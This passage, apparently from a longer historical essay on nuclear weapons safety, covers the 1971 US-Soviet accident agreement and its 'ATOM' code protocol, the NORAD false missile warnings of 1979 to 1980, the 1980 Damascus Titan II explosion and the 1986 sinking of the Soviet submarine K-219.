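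The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies this decision in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), along with later cases in which the United States considered helping other nuclear powers. In his account, both political trust and the complexity of the technology matter. A government can share a simple idea in a speech, but more complicated safety devices require engineers to work together for a long time, because much of what they know is not written down. That work can expose weapon designs, so it requires much more trust. American and Russian laboratories built that trust in the 1990s. Chinese scientists also showed interest in American safety technology, but the United States did not share advanced locks with them.

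The speech may not have been why the Soviet Union adopted coded control. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want it, and their engineers could have thought of it themselves. But the United States gave up very little by making the speech, so even a small chance that it helped would have justified it.

Such cooperation is also easy to lose. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has derailed official American-Chinese work on nuclear security, ten years after they opened a joint centre near Beijing. Experts from both countries still meet there unofficially.

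### The 1971 agreement and the secret messages

By the end of the 1960s, the two governments were also negotiating directly about accidents. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one group at the strategic arms talks worked on exchanging information after a nuclear incident, and another worked on improving the "hot line" between Washington and Moscow. The resulting *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* took effect on 30 September 1971.

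Each side promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. According to a summary by PNND, a network of legislators that supports disarmament, each would take the measures it considered necessary. Neither could inspect the other's safeguards. The duties to communicate were more concrete. Each government had to tell the other at once about any incident that could lead to nuclear war, and give notice of planned missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

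In an emergency, even a short message could take too long, because a missile from a submarine near the coast might land first. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) estimates that two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Translating an incoming message from Russian had usually taken about ten minutes.

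A protocol of September 1976, in effect from 30 March 1977, therefore let each side send the code word "ATOM" and a number. The other side already had the full text that went with it. There were six messages:

1. An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident may have involved a nuclear detonation.
2. Warning systems have detected unidentified objects.
3. Something has interfered with warning systems or their communications.
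4. A missile without a nuclear weapon has gone off course and may leave the sender's territory.
5. The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and wants an urgent explanation.
6. An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the sender wants to prevent a misunderstanding of its own actions.

A government that received the second, third or fifth message had to reply urgently with any relevant information it had. It could decide how much information to send in reply to the other messages.

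The codes saved most of the time needed to write and translate a message, but someone still had to approve it. Under the American procedure, approval had to come from the president, directly or through a senior official. The Pentagon did not know how messages travelled from the Moscow terminal to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, although experience suggested that they reached him very quickly.

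The protocol may have remained entirely secret for over three decades, until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). It could work only if the government sending the message already knew what had gone wrong and the other government believed the message. Moscow could not have used it to warn Washington about B-59, for example.

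## False missile warnings at NORAD, 1979–1980

Between October 1979 and June 1980, American warning systems falsely indicated several times that missiles were heading for North America. Nobody fired a weapon in response, but SAC's bomber crews twice started their engines, and in November 1979 ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off. The causes included a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit, a computer test and a faulty circuit that cost 46 cents.

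After the June 1980 alarms, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two members, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of telephone conference linking NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon's command centre and an alternate command post in Maryland. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared what they saw on their screens. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and took the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

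| Type of conference | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 |

There were nearly seven routine conferences a day, partly because the satellites detected missiles by the heat of their engines, and other heat sources can look similar. Less sensitive satellites would have caused fewer conferences but might have missed a real launch.

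Phillips, in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, gives slightly higher figures of 148 possible threats and five threat assessment conferences. The senators' figures for possible threats, 78 in 1979 and 69 in 1980, total 147. Phillips counts the alarm of 6 June 1980 as the fifth conference, but according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers dealt with that alarm at a lower level.

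### The radar in Oregon

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, had apparently detected a submarine-launched missile that would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off the coast. The object was actually a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Later that day, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that it was "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its "high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left.

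Odom wrote that the duty officer should technically have called a higher-level conference that included Brzezinski and the defense secretary, Harold Brown. The officer did not, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. He was right to depart from the procedure, and Nancy Leveson would call his action unreliable but safe. But a government that intends to launch on warning must decide before the predicted time of impact.

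Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, described an earlier threat assessment conference, in June 1978, which lasted seven minutes until NORAD found a computer error in another radar system. A few weeks before the Oregon alarm, the same system had reported a falling space object with "high confidence". According to the National Security Archive, Odom argued in the autumn of 1979 against the new option of launching missiles under attack. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack, and that the missiles the United States launched would hit empty Soviet silos.

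### A test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack, and the system automatically sent the same warning to the other command centres. Pentagon briefers told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. Wright (2015) still gives this explanation in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

Engineers were using software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's new computer system, the 427M, when the simulated attack passed into the live warning display. Nobody worked out exactly how. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, reported that four months of tests had not reproduced the failure and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

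System design and a lack of money also contributed to the false warning blamed on one technician's mistake with a tape. NORAD had recognized the danger of testing on the operational system and asked for a separate computer, but the request was turned down for "lack of funds".

Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a memo, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon received data from some sensors directly as well as through NORAD, and within a minute they noticed that the warning did not fit the other evidence. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working, and they showed none of the more than 200 incoming submarine missiles on NORAD's display. Officers concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real.

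By then the ten fighters had been ordered up, and the president's command aircraft took off without the president or the defense secretary aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Phillips writes that the crews of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles did, and Wright adds that bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. Brown had the best access to the facts, but he was also trying to reassure the president and suggesting what to tell Congress.

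Brown wrote that a new rule had "eliminated" the chance of a recurrence by barring engineers from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But on 5 and 6 March 1980, test data twice entered the system as real, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). In the first case, a computer at a new radar station mistook a simulated target for a real one. In the second, staff at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. A draft memo by the Joint Staff blamed the operator in Australia, while a Pentagon under secretary wrote that an operator at another station had given the wrong order.

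Officers recognized both errors at once because they knew tests were in progress, and no forces reacted. The precautions taken after November had helped but had not eliminated the problem.

### The call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, tells the best-known story about these alarms in his memoirs, which the National Security Archive quotes. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom telephoned a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

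Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and the passage gives no date. Its mention of exercise tapes suggests the November 1979 alarm, but other details fit 3 June 1980 better. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and the false missile count at SAC rose from 2 to 200 and then to over 2,000.

Odom's notes cast further doubt on the story that he telephoned Brzezinski three times in one night. In October he told Brzezinski that he could have put him and the president on the line instantly, so he evidently had not. His November note about Brown's memo does not mention a night call. The National Security Archive published his comment on the June alarm in 2020: "I monitored the call last night – eerie". Odom wrote many such notes to Brzezinski, and if this was one of them, it was an odd thing to tell a man he had telephoned three times that night.

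After the November alarm, the New York Times reported that nobody had thought the warning urgent enough to notify top officials. In 2012 the Archive suspected that officials were hiding the call to Brzezinski, but the newspaper report may have been true. Brzezinski may have received a call during one of these alarms, but the surviving story seems to combine details from two of them.

### Brezhnev's complaint

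The report that nobody had told the top officials was probably meant to calm the American public, but it alarmed Moscow. On 14 November, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a secret message saying the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that there should be no errors in such matters. He was especially worried that American leaders had not known about it at the time. The secret protocol of 1976 provided a coded message about unidentified objects on warning systems, but Brezhnev based his complaint on American press reports.

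Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviet leaders had reason to worry. He wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him. The Pentagon drafted a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and said that American forces were under reliable control. Shulman found the wording "gratuitously insulting". Secretary of State Cyrus Vance approved the draft by accident and then did not want to reopen the matter.

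A mid-level official delivered the reply to the Soviet embassy on 4 December. The Soviet government answered that it had not wanted a polemic and that its concern was "profound and natural".

The State Department briefed the NATO allies before it answered Brezhnev. NATO was about to decide whether to put new American missiles in Western Europe, and the department feared that Moscow would use the false alarm to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons. It wrongly told the allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert.

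### A chip and a string of zeros

The next threat assessment conference concerned real missiles. On the night of 14–15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for training. NORAD projected that one of them might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

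The three alarms that followed in May and June all came from one device, a small computer called a multiplexer. It put the results from NORAD's main computers into messages for the other command posts. NORAD continuously sent these posts test messages to check that the lines were working. The test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty integrated circuit replaced some of these zeros with 2s at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200.

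The error turned the test message into a normal-looking report of an attack, because only the zeros had shown that it was a test. In most systems, such an error would have produced an obviously damaged message. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because their own screens received the data by another route and showed nothing unusual, and they had no display of what NORAD was sending to the other command posts.

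The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes the three failures. On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody took any action beyond starting a technical investigation. The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer:

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, and soon 200 |
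| Less than 2 | SAC orders its crews to start their engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 long-range missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 long-range missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC had telephoned NORAD soon after the first display and learned that NORAD saw no missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

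The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the Pacific Command had standing procedures for such a conference, so it prepared its airborne command post for launch without waiting for the conference's conclusion. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. The president's command aircraft also taxied into position near Washington, but the Pentagon held it on the ground, according to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive.

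NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the error returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again. After 3 June, technicians had added a program to catch such errors, but it did not stop this one. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

It was hard to prove that the circuit had caused the June alarms. Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Engineers had also found tarnish on its pins, but several laboratories ruled this out as the cause. A Ford Aerospace study concluded that the chip itself was the cause.

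### How often a warning would be real

A warning system can detect nearly every attack and still give mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. The numbers here are only illustrative. The four threat assessment conferences and the alarm of 6 June make five serious false alarms in 18 months, or about 3.3 a year. Suppose that the chance of a real Soviet attack was 1 in 1,000 a year and that the system would certainly detect it. The proportion of serious alarms that are real is then

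0.001 / (0.001 + 3.3) ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%.

Now suppose that, in one week of a severe crisis, the chance of an attack is 1 in 100. The expected number of false alarms in a week is 3.3/52, or about 0.0635, so the proportion becomes

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0635) ≈ 0.136, or about 13.6%.

The same numbers on the screen would be about 450 times as likely to indicate a real attack. An officer would be right to take the alarm more seriously, but it would still probably be false. The real figure might be lower, because alerts and hurried changes cause extra false alarms, as they did in October 1962.

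Other sensors can change the result far more than the political situation does. Suppose the satellites and radars would miss a real mass attack only once in 1,000 times. If they show nothing during the crisis-week alarm, the chance that it is real drops from 13.6% to about 0.016%. The calculation depends on the other sensors being independent and working properly, and on nothing else setting them off. A Soviet missile test during the alarm could remove much of this reassurance. The same reasoning applied to Soviet officers, whose satellites gave a false alarm in September 1983.

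### Brown's "human safeguards"

Brown was more worried in private than his public message suggested. In his memo of 7 June 1980, he told Carter that the latest failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one, but he still trusted the people who read the screens. A week later, *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) recommended telling the public that human safeguards "will catch all false alerts" and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information.

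Officers had recognized every false alarm, and starting a bomber's engines did not launch an attack. Strategic Air Command had to prepare its bombers on any warning because it no longer kept armed ones in the air. Brown noted that these preparations were a much smaller measure than the old airborne alert. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. The Press (1980), a New Zealand newspaper, reported a claim by TASS, the official Soviet news agency, that the world had been on the brink of nuclear war for several minutes. This was an exaggeration, since only the president could order an attack.

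A few successes in catching false alarms cannot show that there is "no chance" of failure, especially when they all happened outside a severe crisis. Scott Sagan argued that the outcome might have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a period of higher tension. He also thought officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than admit organizational failings. Hartinger had promised "stringent safeguards" in March, and three more alarms followed within three months.

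The timing of the alarms supports Bruce Blair's objection that the launch-under-attack option weakened the safeguard of confirming an attack first. Officers took nearly six minutes to formally dismiss the November alarm, possibly longer than the whole warning time for a submarine attack. The conference on 3 June lasted 32 minutes, about the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile. The officers had reached the right conclusion much sooner, but a president asking for a firm answer might have had to decide before he got one.

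Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers knew that the June data were false. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data, a question about the "always" side of the always/never problem. Human judgment had prevented an overreaction to the false data, but nobody had shown that it would work equally well in a real attack.

Reporters also asked whether the Soviet Union seeing American forces go on alert could set off a chain reaction. A defense official replied that he hoped the Soviet system was as secure as the American one.

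### What Congress and the auditors changed

Brown wanted the Pentagon to be "brutally honest internally" but to make the repairs with "a minimum of publicity". Odom wanted an outside inquiry. He wrote in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". His motives were partly political. He suggested James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, as chairman because he thought this would give the inquiry Republican support and keep Schlesinger from criticizing the administration that summer.

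Hart had already visited NORAD after the November alarm to ask why engineers could run tests on the operational computers. The June alarms brought the Senate investigation and more work by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. NORAD and SAC made several changes:

- NORAD changed the line-test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning.
- Its computers began checking that an outgoing message matched the original data.
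- NORAD's officers got a display of what they were sending, and an alarm that sounded if a real warning went out.
- SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers, under most conditions.
- The command posts kept a telephone line open so that officers could quickly correct a false display.

NORAD also got a separate test facility, which began limited operation in September 1980. Approval took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* concluded that the facility should keep test data out of the live system and that the new messages and checks should prevent alarms like those in June.

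External review seems to have helped, even though outsiders could not see inside Cheyenne Mountain. The November alarm reached the press within days, partly because so many people knew of it, and senators could then question officers about the lack of a test computer. It is unclear how much Congress contributed, since Brown and NORAD had started some repairs before the Senate investigation.

Congress had also contributed to NORAD's difficulties. Hart and Goldwater found that congressional pressure to shrink air-defence headquarters had helped split management of the warning system among several Air Force commands. They found no evidence that this had caused the June failures, but they wanted one commander to manage the system's resources. Federal law also made NORAD buy its computers under much the same rules as those for payroll computers. The system in use had been conceived in 1968 but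 entered service only in 1979. The senators recommended exempting the warning system from the normal purchasing rules. The GAO wanted NORAD freed from any requirement to use the military's standard command computers, which did not meet its needs.

According to Blair, warning failures continued after 1980 but did not lead to alerts. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported that the warning system still used incompatible computers and that the central command post would not have an uninterruptible power supply until that November.

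## Two missile explosions: Damascus in 1980 and the submarine K-219 in 1986

In September 1980 an American missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and in October 1986 a Soviet missile exploded inside the submarine K-219 near Bermuda. Both missiles carried nuclear warheads, but neither explosion was nuclear. The accidents were physically alike, which makes the two governments' behavior easier to compare.

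Both missiles ran on a liquid fuel and a liquid oxidizer, which supplies the oxygen to burn the fuel. The two liquids ignite on contact and are poisonous and corrosive, which makes them hazardous to store for years. Commanders kept them in the missiles anyway so that the missiles could launch quickly. The older Titan I had to be raised from its silo and fuelled, which took about 20 minutes, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Explosive era*. The Mobility Forum's *AMC Heritage* (2020) reports that the Titan II, which was kept fuelled, could leave its silo in under a minute.

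### An old missile kept in service

The United States had 54 Titan IIs, 18 each in Arkansas, Kansas and Arizona. Each carried a 9-megaton warhead, about 600 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Air Force had planned to replace them in 1971 with Minuteman missiles, whose solid fuel was safer, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *No danger from Titan warhead seen by US Defense Department*. But the Titans made up about a third of the payload capacity of America's 1,054 land-based missiles, which gave them bargaining value in arms talks. In 1972 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, offered to scrap them if the Soviet Union cut its own heaviest missiles, but the Soviets refused and the Titans remained in service.

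The Air Force counted 125 leaks between 1975 and 1979, or about one every two weeks. A summary by the Center for Defense Information, reprinted in The Broken Arrow Project's *September 19, 1980*, calls these 125 events "accidents", so the count may include other mishaps. It blames corroding seals for the growing number of leaks. Some earlier accidents were serious:

- In August 1965 a fire in a silo at Searcy, Arkansas, killed 53 civilian workers.
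- In January 1978 oxidizer leaked at the Damascus site itself. A poisonous cloud 3,000 feet long drifted across a highway, and four people became ill.
- In August 1978 an oxidizer leak at Rock, Kansas, killed two airmen and injured about 30 people.
- In August 1979 somebody dropped a metal rod onto a circuit breaker in a silo near Heber Springs, Arkansas, and the resulting fire nearly destroyed the missile.

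Senators from the states that hosted Titan missiles asked for hearings on the missile's safety in 1979. Bob Dole of Kansas asked again in April 1980, but the Armed Services Committee passed his requests to its staff. On 16 September 1980, three days before the Damascus missile exploded, the Senate accepted an amendment by Dole and David Pryor of Arkansas that required warning sirens at every Titan site.

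### Eight and a half hours at Damascus

At about 6:30 p.m. on 18 September, two airmen were doing a routine pressure check near the top of the missile. David Powell, 21, was an experienced technician, and Jeffrey Plumb, 19, was still in training. Ken Grunewald, a retired missile officer who was at SAC headquarters in Nebraska that night, told the Democrat-Gazette that the team had forgotten the proper wrench. They used an unauthorized one that had been serving as a doorstop in the silo. Its heavy socket came off, fell about 70 feet, bounced off the missile's mount and punctured the first-stage fuel tank.

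The Air Force had no procedure for this, according to OETA, a public television station, and SAC's command centre had no checklist for it either. Nobody could have predicted the exact bounce, but a dropped object was foreseeable, since one had nearly destroyed a Titan 13 months earlier.

SAC's leaders, hundreds of miles from the silo, spent the next eight hours trying to decide what to do. By 9 p.m. the Air Force had withdrawn everybody from the complex, and an hour later its police began evacuating nearby residents. The withdrawal protected the crew, but anybody who wanted to measure the fuel vapour then had to get back in.

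The Air Force's rescuers had to break through barriers built to keep intruders out of the complex. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)* describes how Rex Hukle and Greg Devlin, under orders, cut down a security fence and broke through a locked steel door with a crowbar. They could not open the blast doors further in, and Devlin later wrote that their air was running low. The barriers delayed the rescuers while they used up their air, an example of the conflict between security and safety that the Drell panel warned could occur.

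Senior Airman David Livingston and Sergeant Jeff Kennedy then went in and found the highest vapour level their instruments could show. They came back up at about 3 a.m. to await instructions. As they sat down on the edge of the entrance, the missile exploded. The explosion threw the 740-ton silo door 200 feet into the air, and Kennedy landed 150 feet from the silo with a broken leg. Livingston lay in the rubble for some time before anyone found him, and he died that day. Another 21 people were injured.

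High-reliability theorists would have let the people nearest the missile act on their own, but at Damascus those people had to wait for decisions from others who could not see it. It is unclear whether local control would have saved the missile, because nobody on the site had a tested way to stop the leak or clear the vapour. But it might have kept Livingston and Kennedy out of the complex, since their readings were of little use without a plan to act on them.

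The warhead landed about 100 feet from the entry gate, according to the Encyclopedia, or 200 feet from the silo, according to Grunewald. The Center for Defense Information's figure of 600 feet is probably a mistake, since the silo door travelled roughly that far. Another Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry, *Titan II ICBM Launch Complex Sites*, says searchers found the warhead damaged but basically intact, with no detectable radioactive leak. Grunewald said that it "was never in danger of detonating." The fact that it did not detonate doesn't prove this, as Goldsboro had shown, and engineers at Sandia already doubted that older warheads would stay safe in every accident.

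### What the inquiries recommended

Defense Secretary Harold Brown asked the Air Force to examine the Titan. Bob Dole called this "another half-step", according to *Secretary Brown's Call for Investigation a 'Half-Step'; Stennis Assures Quick Action* (1980), from his office. John Stennis, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, promised Dole a committee investigation.

A congressional inquiry judged the missile essentially reliable, and in February 1981 Aviation Week (1981) printed an official panel's conclusion that the system was "safe and supportable" and in good physical condition. These judgments are hard to reconcile with a leak every two weeks. The inquiry and the panel may have meant only that crews could keep the missiles working, which is what Nancy Leveson calls reliability rather than safety.

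Congress's recommendations on secrecy were more useful. The inquiry called for better communication with local officials and for a change, after accidents, to SAC's policy of neither confirming nor denying that a warhead was present. During the emergency the Air Force had told people outside the fence very little. Reporters waited on the highway without knowing that the missile might explode. Afterwards an airman lifted his gas mask to tell them to go as far and as fast as they could. SAC kept to its policy even after Pentagon officials had confirmed that the missile had carried a warhead.

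*The Sleeping Giant* (Anthony, 2018), a history thesis on the Titan programme in Arkansas and Kansas, argues that officials understood the dangers of living near a silo but refused to inform residents and workers properly. Dole urged Congress to keep the siren amendment in the final bill and regretted that "it took another accident" to show the need for sirens. The Air Force installed them in 1981.

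The Air Force never rebuilt the Damascus silo because a replacement would have cost an estimated $225 million. Instead, it filled the site with soil, gravel and concrete debris. It dismantled the other Titans between 1982 and 1987. The accident and the senators' pressure probably made the missile harder to justify, but they were not the only reasons for its retirement, since the Air Force had wanted to replace it since before 1971.

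### A borrowed submarine

K-219, a submarine of the type NATO called "Yankee", entered service in 1971 with 16 missiles. The most detailed account of its loss is by Igor Kurdin, who was the submarine's executive officer from 1983 to 1986, and Wayne Grasdock, an American naval officer. They sympathize with the crew but also report its mistakes.

In the 1980s the Soviet navy sent its missile submarines closer to the American coast in response to new American missiles in Western Europe. Each submarine now made two or three patrols a year, more than the repair yards could support. K-219 sailed on 4 September 1986 with the crew of another submarine, K-241. During training the navy had replaced 11 of that crew's 31 officers, including the one in charge of the missiles, and 16 of its 38 warrant officers. The captain, Igor Britanov, could have refused to sail, but the navy would have sent somebody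 else.

The navy had already seen the danger of such crews in June 1983, when the submarine K-429 sank during a weapons check and 16 men died. Only 43 of the 120 people aboard belonged to its regular crew. According to Kurdin and Grasdock, commanders still could not discuss whether a crew was competent or knew how to work together. By preventing such discussion, the Soviet regime, or at least the navy's version of it, seems to have made an organizational problem worse.

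### From a drip to a sinking

The accident began while K-219 was diving after a routine radio session on 3 October.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 October, 05:14 | Two men notice water dripping from missile tube 6 |
| 05:25 | Britanov orders the submarine up to 46 metres, and the crew starts pumping out the tube |
| 05:32 | Brown oxidizer vapour escapes from the tube |
| 05:38 | The missile explodes |
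| 4 October, 01:00 | Most of the crew has left for Soviet merchant ships |
| 5 October, 18:15 | A merchant ship begins towing the submarine |
| 6 October, 06:20 | The towline breaks |
| 11:02 | K-219 sinks in about 5,500 metres of water |

A special commission later concluded that seawater had flooded the tube and broken the missile's casing, which let propellant escape. Pressure then built up under the closed cover. The explosion destroyed the cover, and three men died in the missile compartment.

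The submarine surfaced within minutes, and for a while the situation was stable. The crew's efforts to deal with the damaged tube caused much of the later trouble. Pumping released more oxidizer into the compartment, and water from the pumps soaked the switchboards and started a fire. Men going in and out spread the gas. Smoke moved through the ventilation system, and officers mistook some of it for more fires. Each measure made sense by itself, but together they interacted in the way Charles Perrow feared.

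When part of the electrical supply failed, the starboard reactor's emergency system started, but the control assemblies did not drop all the way, so someone had to lower them by hand. Lieutenant Nikolai Belikov and Seaman Sergei Preminin entered the reactor compartment three times. Belikov lost consciousness, and Preminin went on working alone. By then the pressure in the reactor compartment was higher than in the adjoining one, so neither he nor the men outside could open the door. He could not open a vent either, and after a while he stopped answering.

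The gas also drove the radio operators from their post, so K-219 never received the damage-control advice that the navy's commander had sent. At least on the first day, Britanov therefore had the freedom to act that the airmen at Damascus lacked. His crew shut down both reactors and most of the men survived, but they lost the submarine. Authority to act locally helps less when the people at the scene hardly know one another or their equipment.

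### The dead and the warheads

Four men died in the accident itself, the three in the missile compartment and Preminin. The official Soviet announcement reported three deaths, although by then Preminin had probably been dead for many hours. The National Interest's *Newly Exposed Documents Reveal a Hidden Chapter on the Sunken Russian Submarine* says five men eventually died, a count that may include a later death.

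The number of warheads is less certain, but the safest figure is about 30 on the missiles, perhaps with a few more on torpedoes. American estimates at the time, such as the one in Time's *Science*, gave each missile two warheads, so 16 missiles would have carried 32. The explosion destroyed or threw out the missile in tube 6, which leaves 30 on the submarine when it sank. The National Security Archive (2016) also gives "about 30". Two articles from Bernews, in Bermuda, give higher totals. *History* (2010) has 34, which would fit if the submarine also had two nuclear torpedoes, and *Kremlin Files Shed New Light On Sub Disaster* (2019) has 42, including torpedoes, without a breakdown.

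Admiral Vladimir Chernavin, head of the Soviet navy, told Soviet leaders that the warheads would not produce a nuclear explosion, but that under certain conditions an explosion equivalent to 40 kilograms of TNT might disperse plutonium in the sea. American officials also saw no danger of a nuclear explosion. According to the environmental group Bellona, Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister in 1986, later claimed that there had been a real danger of an uncontrolled attack on three American cities. He made the claim around the premiere of a film about the accident, and Kurdin and Grasdock's account does not support it. The crew temporarily lost its readings from the other missiles, but Britanov feared that they would explode where they were.

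### Did an American submarine hit K-219?

The Soviet Union claimed that K-219 had collided with an American submarine. The US Navy denied this, and so did Britanov, who told Kurdin and Grasdock, "There was no collision." His denial is good evidence because a collision would have helped clear him. He said nobody in Russia invited him to lecture, because he would not tell the story his government wanted.

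Soviet leaders also had a chance to raise a collision in private when the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, discussed the accident on the day the submarine sank (Politburo, 1986). Mikhail Gorbachev asked about sabotage, and Chernavin replied that he had no information to support that. Nobody mentioned an American submarine hitting K-219, although it would have been a convenient explanation.

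The slow start also fits a leak better than a collision. Water first dripped and became a stream only when the crew tried to tighten the seal, and the explosion came 24 minutes after they noticed the leak. The commission did not establish how the water got in. It thought earlier mechanical damage might have kept the cover from sealing, so a collision remains possible. Kurdin and Grasdock, however, suspect that somebody had failed to check the last maintenance work on the tube.

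### Blaming the crews

Gorbachev's first question about the cause was whether the crew had been incompetent or cowardly. When Chernavin mentioned a possible short circuit from a pump, Gorbachev asked, "So they were incompetent?" Chernavin said this was only a guess. The meeting ended with a promise of an objective investigation, but also with an order for the armed forces to improve discipline and follow the operating rules. No one in the transcript mentions the number of patrols or the replacement of a third of the officers.

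Gorbachev also asked whether instructions from the naval commission in Moscow had limited the crew's initiative. Chernavin said no, but he was hardly neutral, since the commission was the navy's own.

A criminal investigation lasted almost a year. According to the National Interest, prosecutors charged Britanov with negligence, sabotage and treason. The National Security Archive reports that all charges were dropped in 1987, but the navy discharged him, along with the deputy political officer and the engineering officer, for failing in their duties. Preminin was the only crew member to receive an award, a posthumous medal.

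The Air Force treated its men less harshly, but it also looked first at the people nearest the missile. It officially reprimanded Kennedy, then in May 1981 awarded medals for heroism to him, Livingston and four others. The story of the forgotten wrench is probably true, and using the wrong tool was a mistake. But neither explains why a falling socket could destroy a missile, or why the Air Force kept such missiles long after it had planned to retire them.

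Blaming the crews spared senior officers from having to defend the patrol schedule or the age of the missiles, as Scott Sagan would have expected. An American airman risked his career, while Britanov faced a criminal trial. He left his sinking submarine only when the navy's commander ordered him to, and American officials quoted by Stars and Stripes (1986) thought he had first refused rescue out of fear, pride or both.

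### Chernobyl and the aircraft overhead

On Saturday 4 October, about a day after the explosion, Gorbachev sent President Reagan a message about the fire. Tass announced the fire two hours later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986), which called it the first accident of its kind that Moscow had officially confirmed. The National Security Archive says the Americans learned of the fire on 3 October, but Reagan's diary and the newspapers date the message to the 4th. Even a day's delay was remarkably fast for the Soviet government, which had concealed a far deadlier missile explosion at Baikonur in 1960 and, if the Monitor was right, had never confirmed the loss of K-429 either.

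A nuclear reactor at Chernobyl had exploded in April, and Moscow had delayed reporting it. After Gorbachev's message, Reagan wrote in *Diary Entry* (1986), "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The Harvard Crimson's *Stricken Soviet Sub `Dead in Water'* (1986) reported that Secretary of State George Shultz similarly said the Soviets had "got badly burned at Chernobyl".

Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was less impressed, pointing out in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Put Out Fire on Sub, Tow It Northeast* (1986) that the submarine was too close to the American coast to hide. American patrol aircraft circled it all weekend. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger correctly judged from their photographs that the explosion must have killed more than three people.

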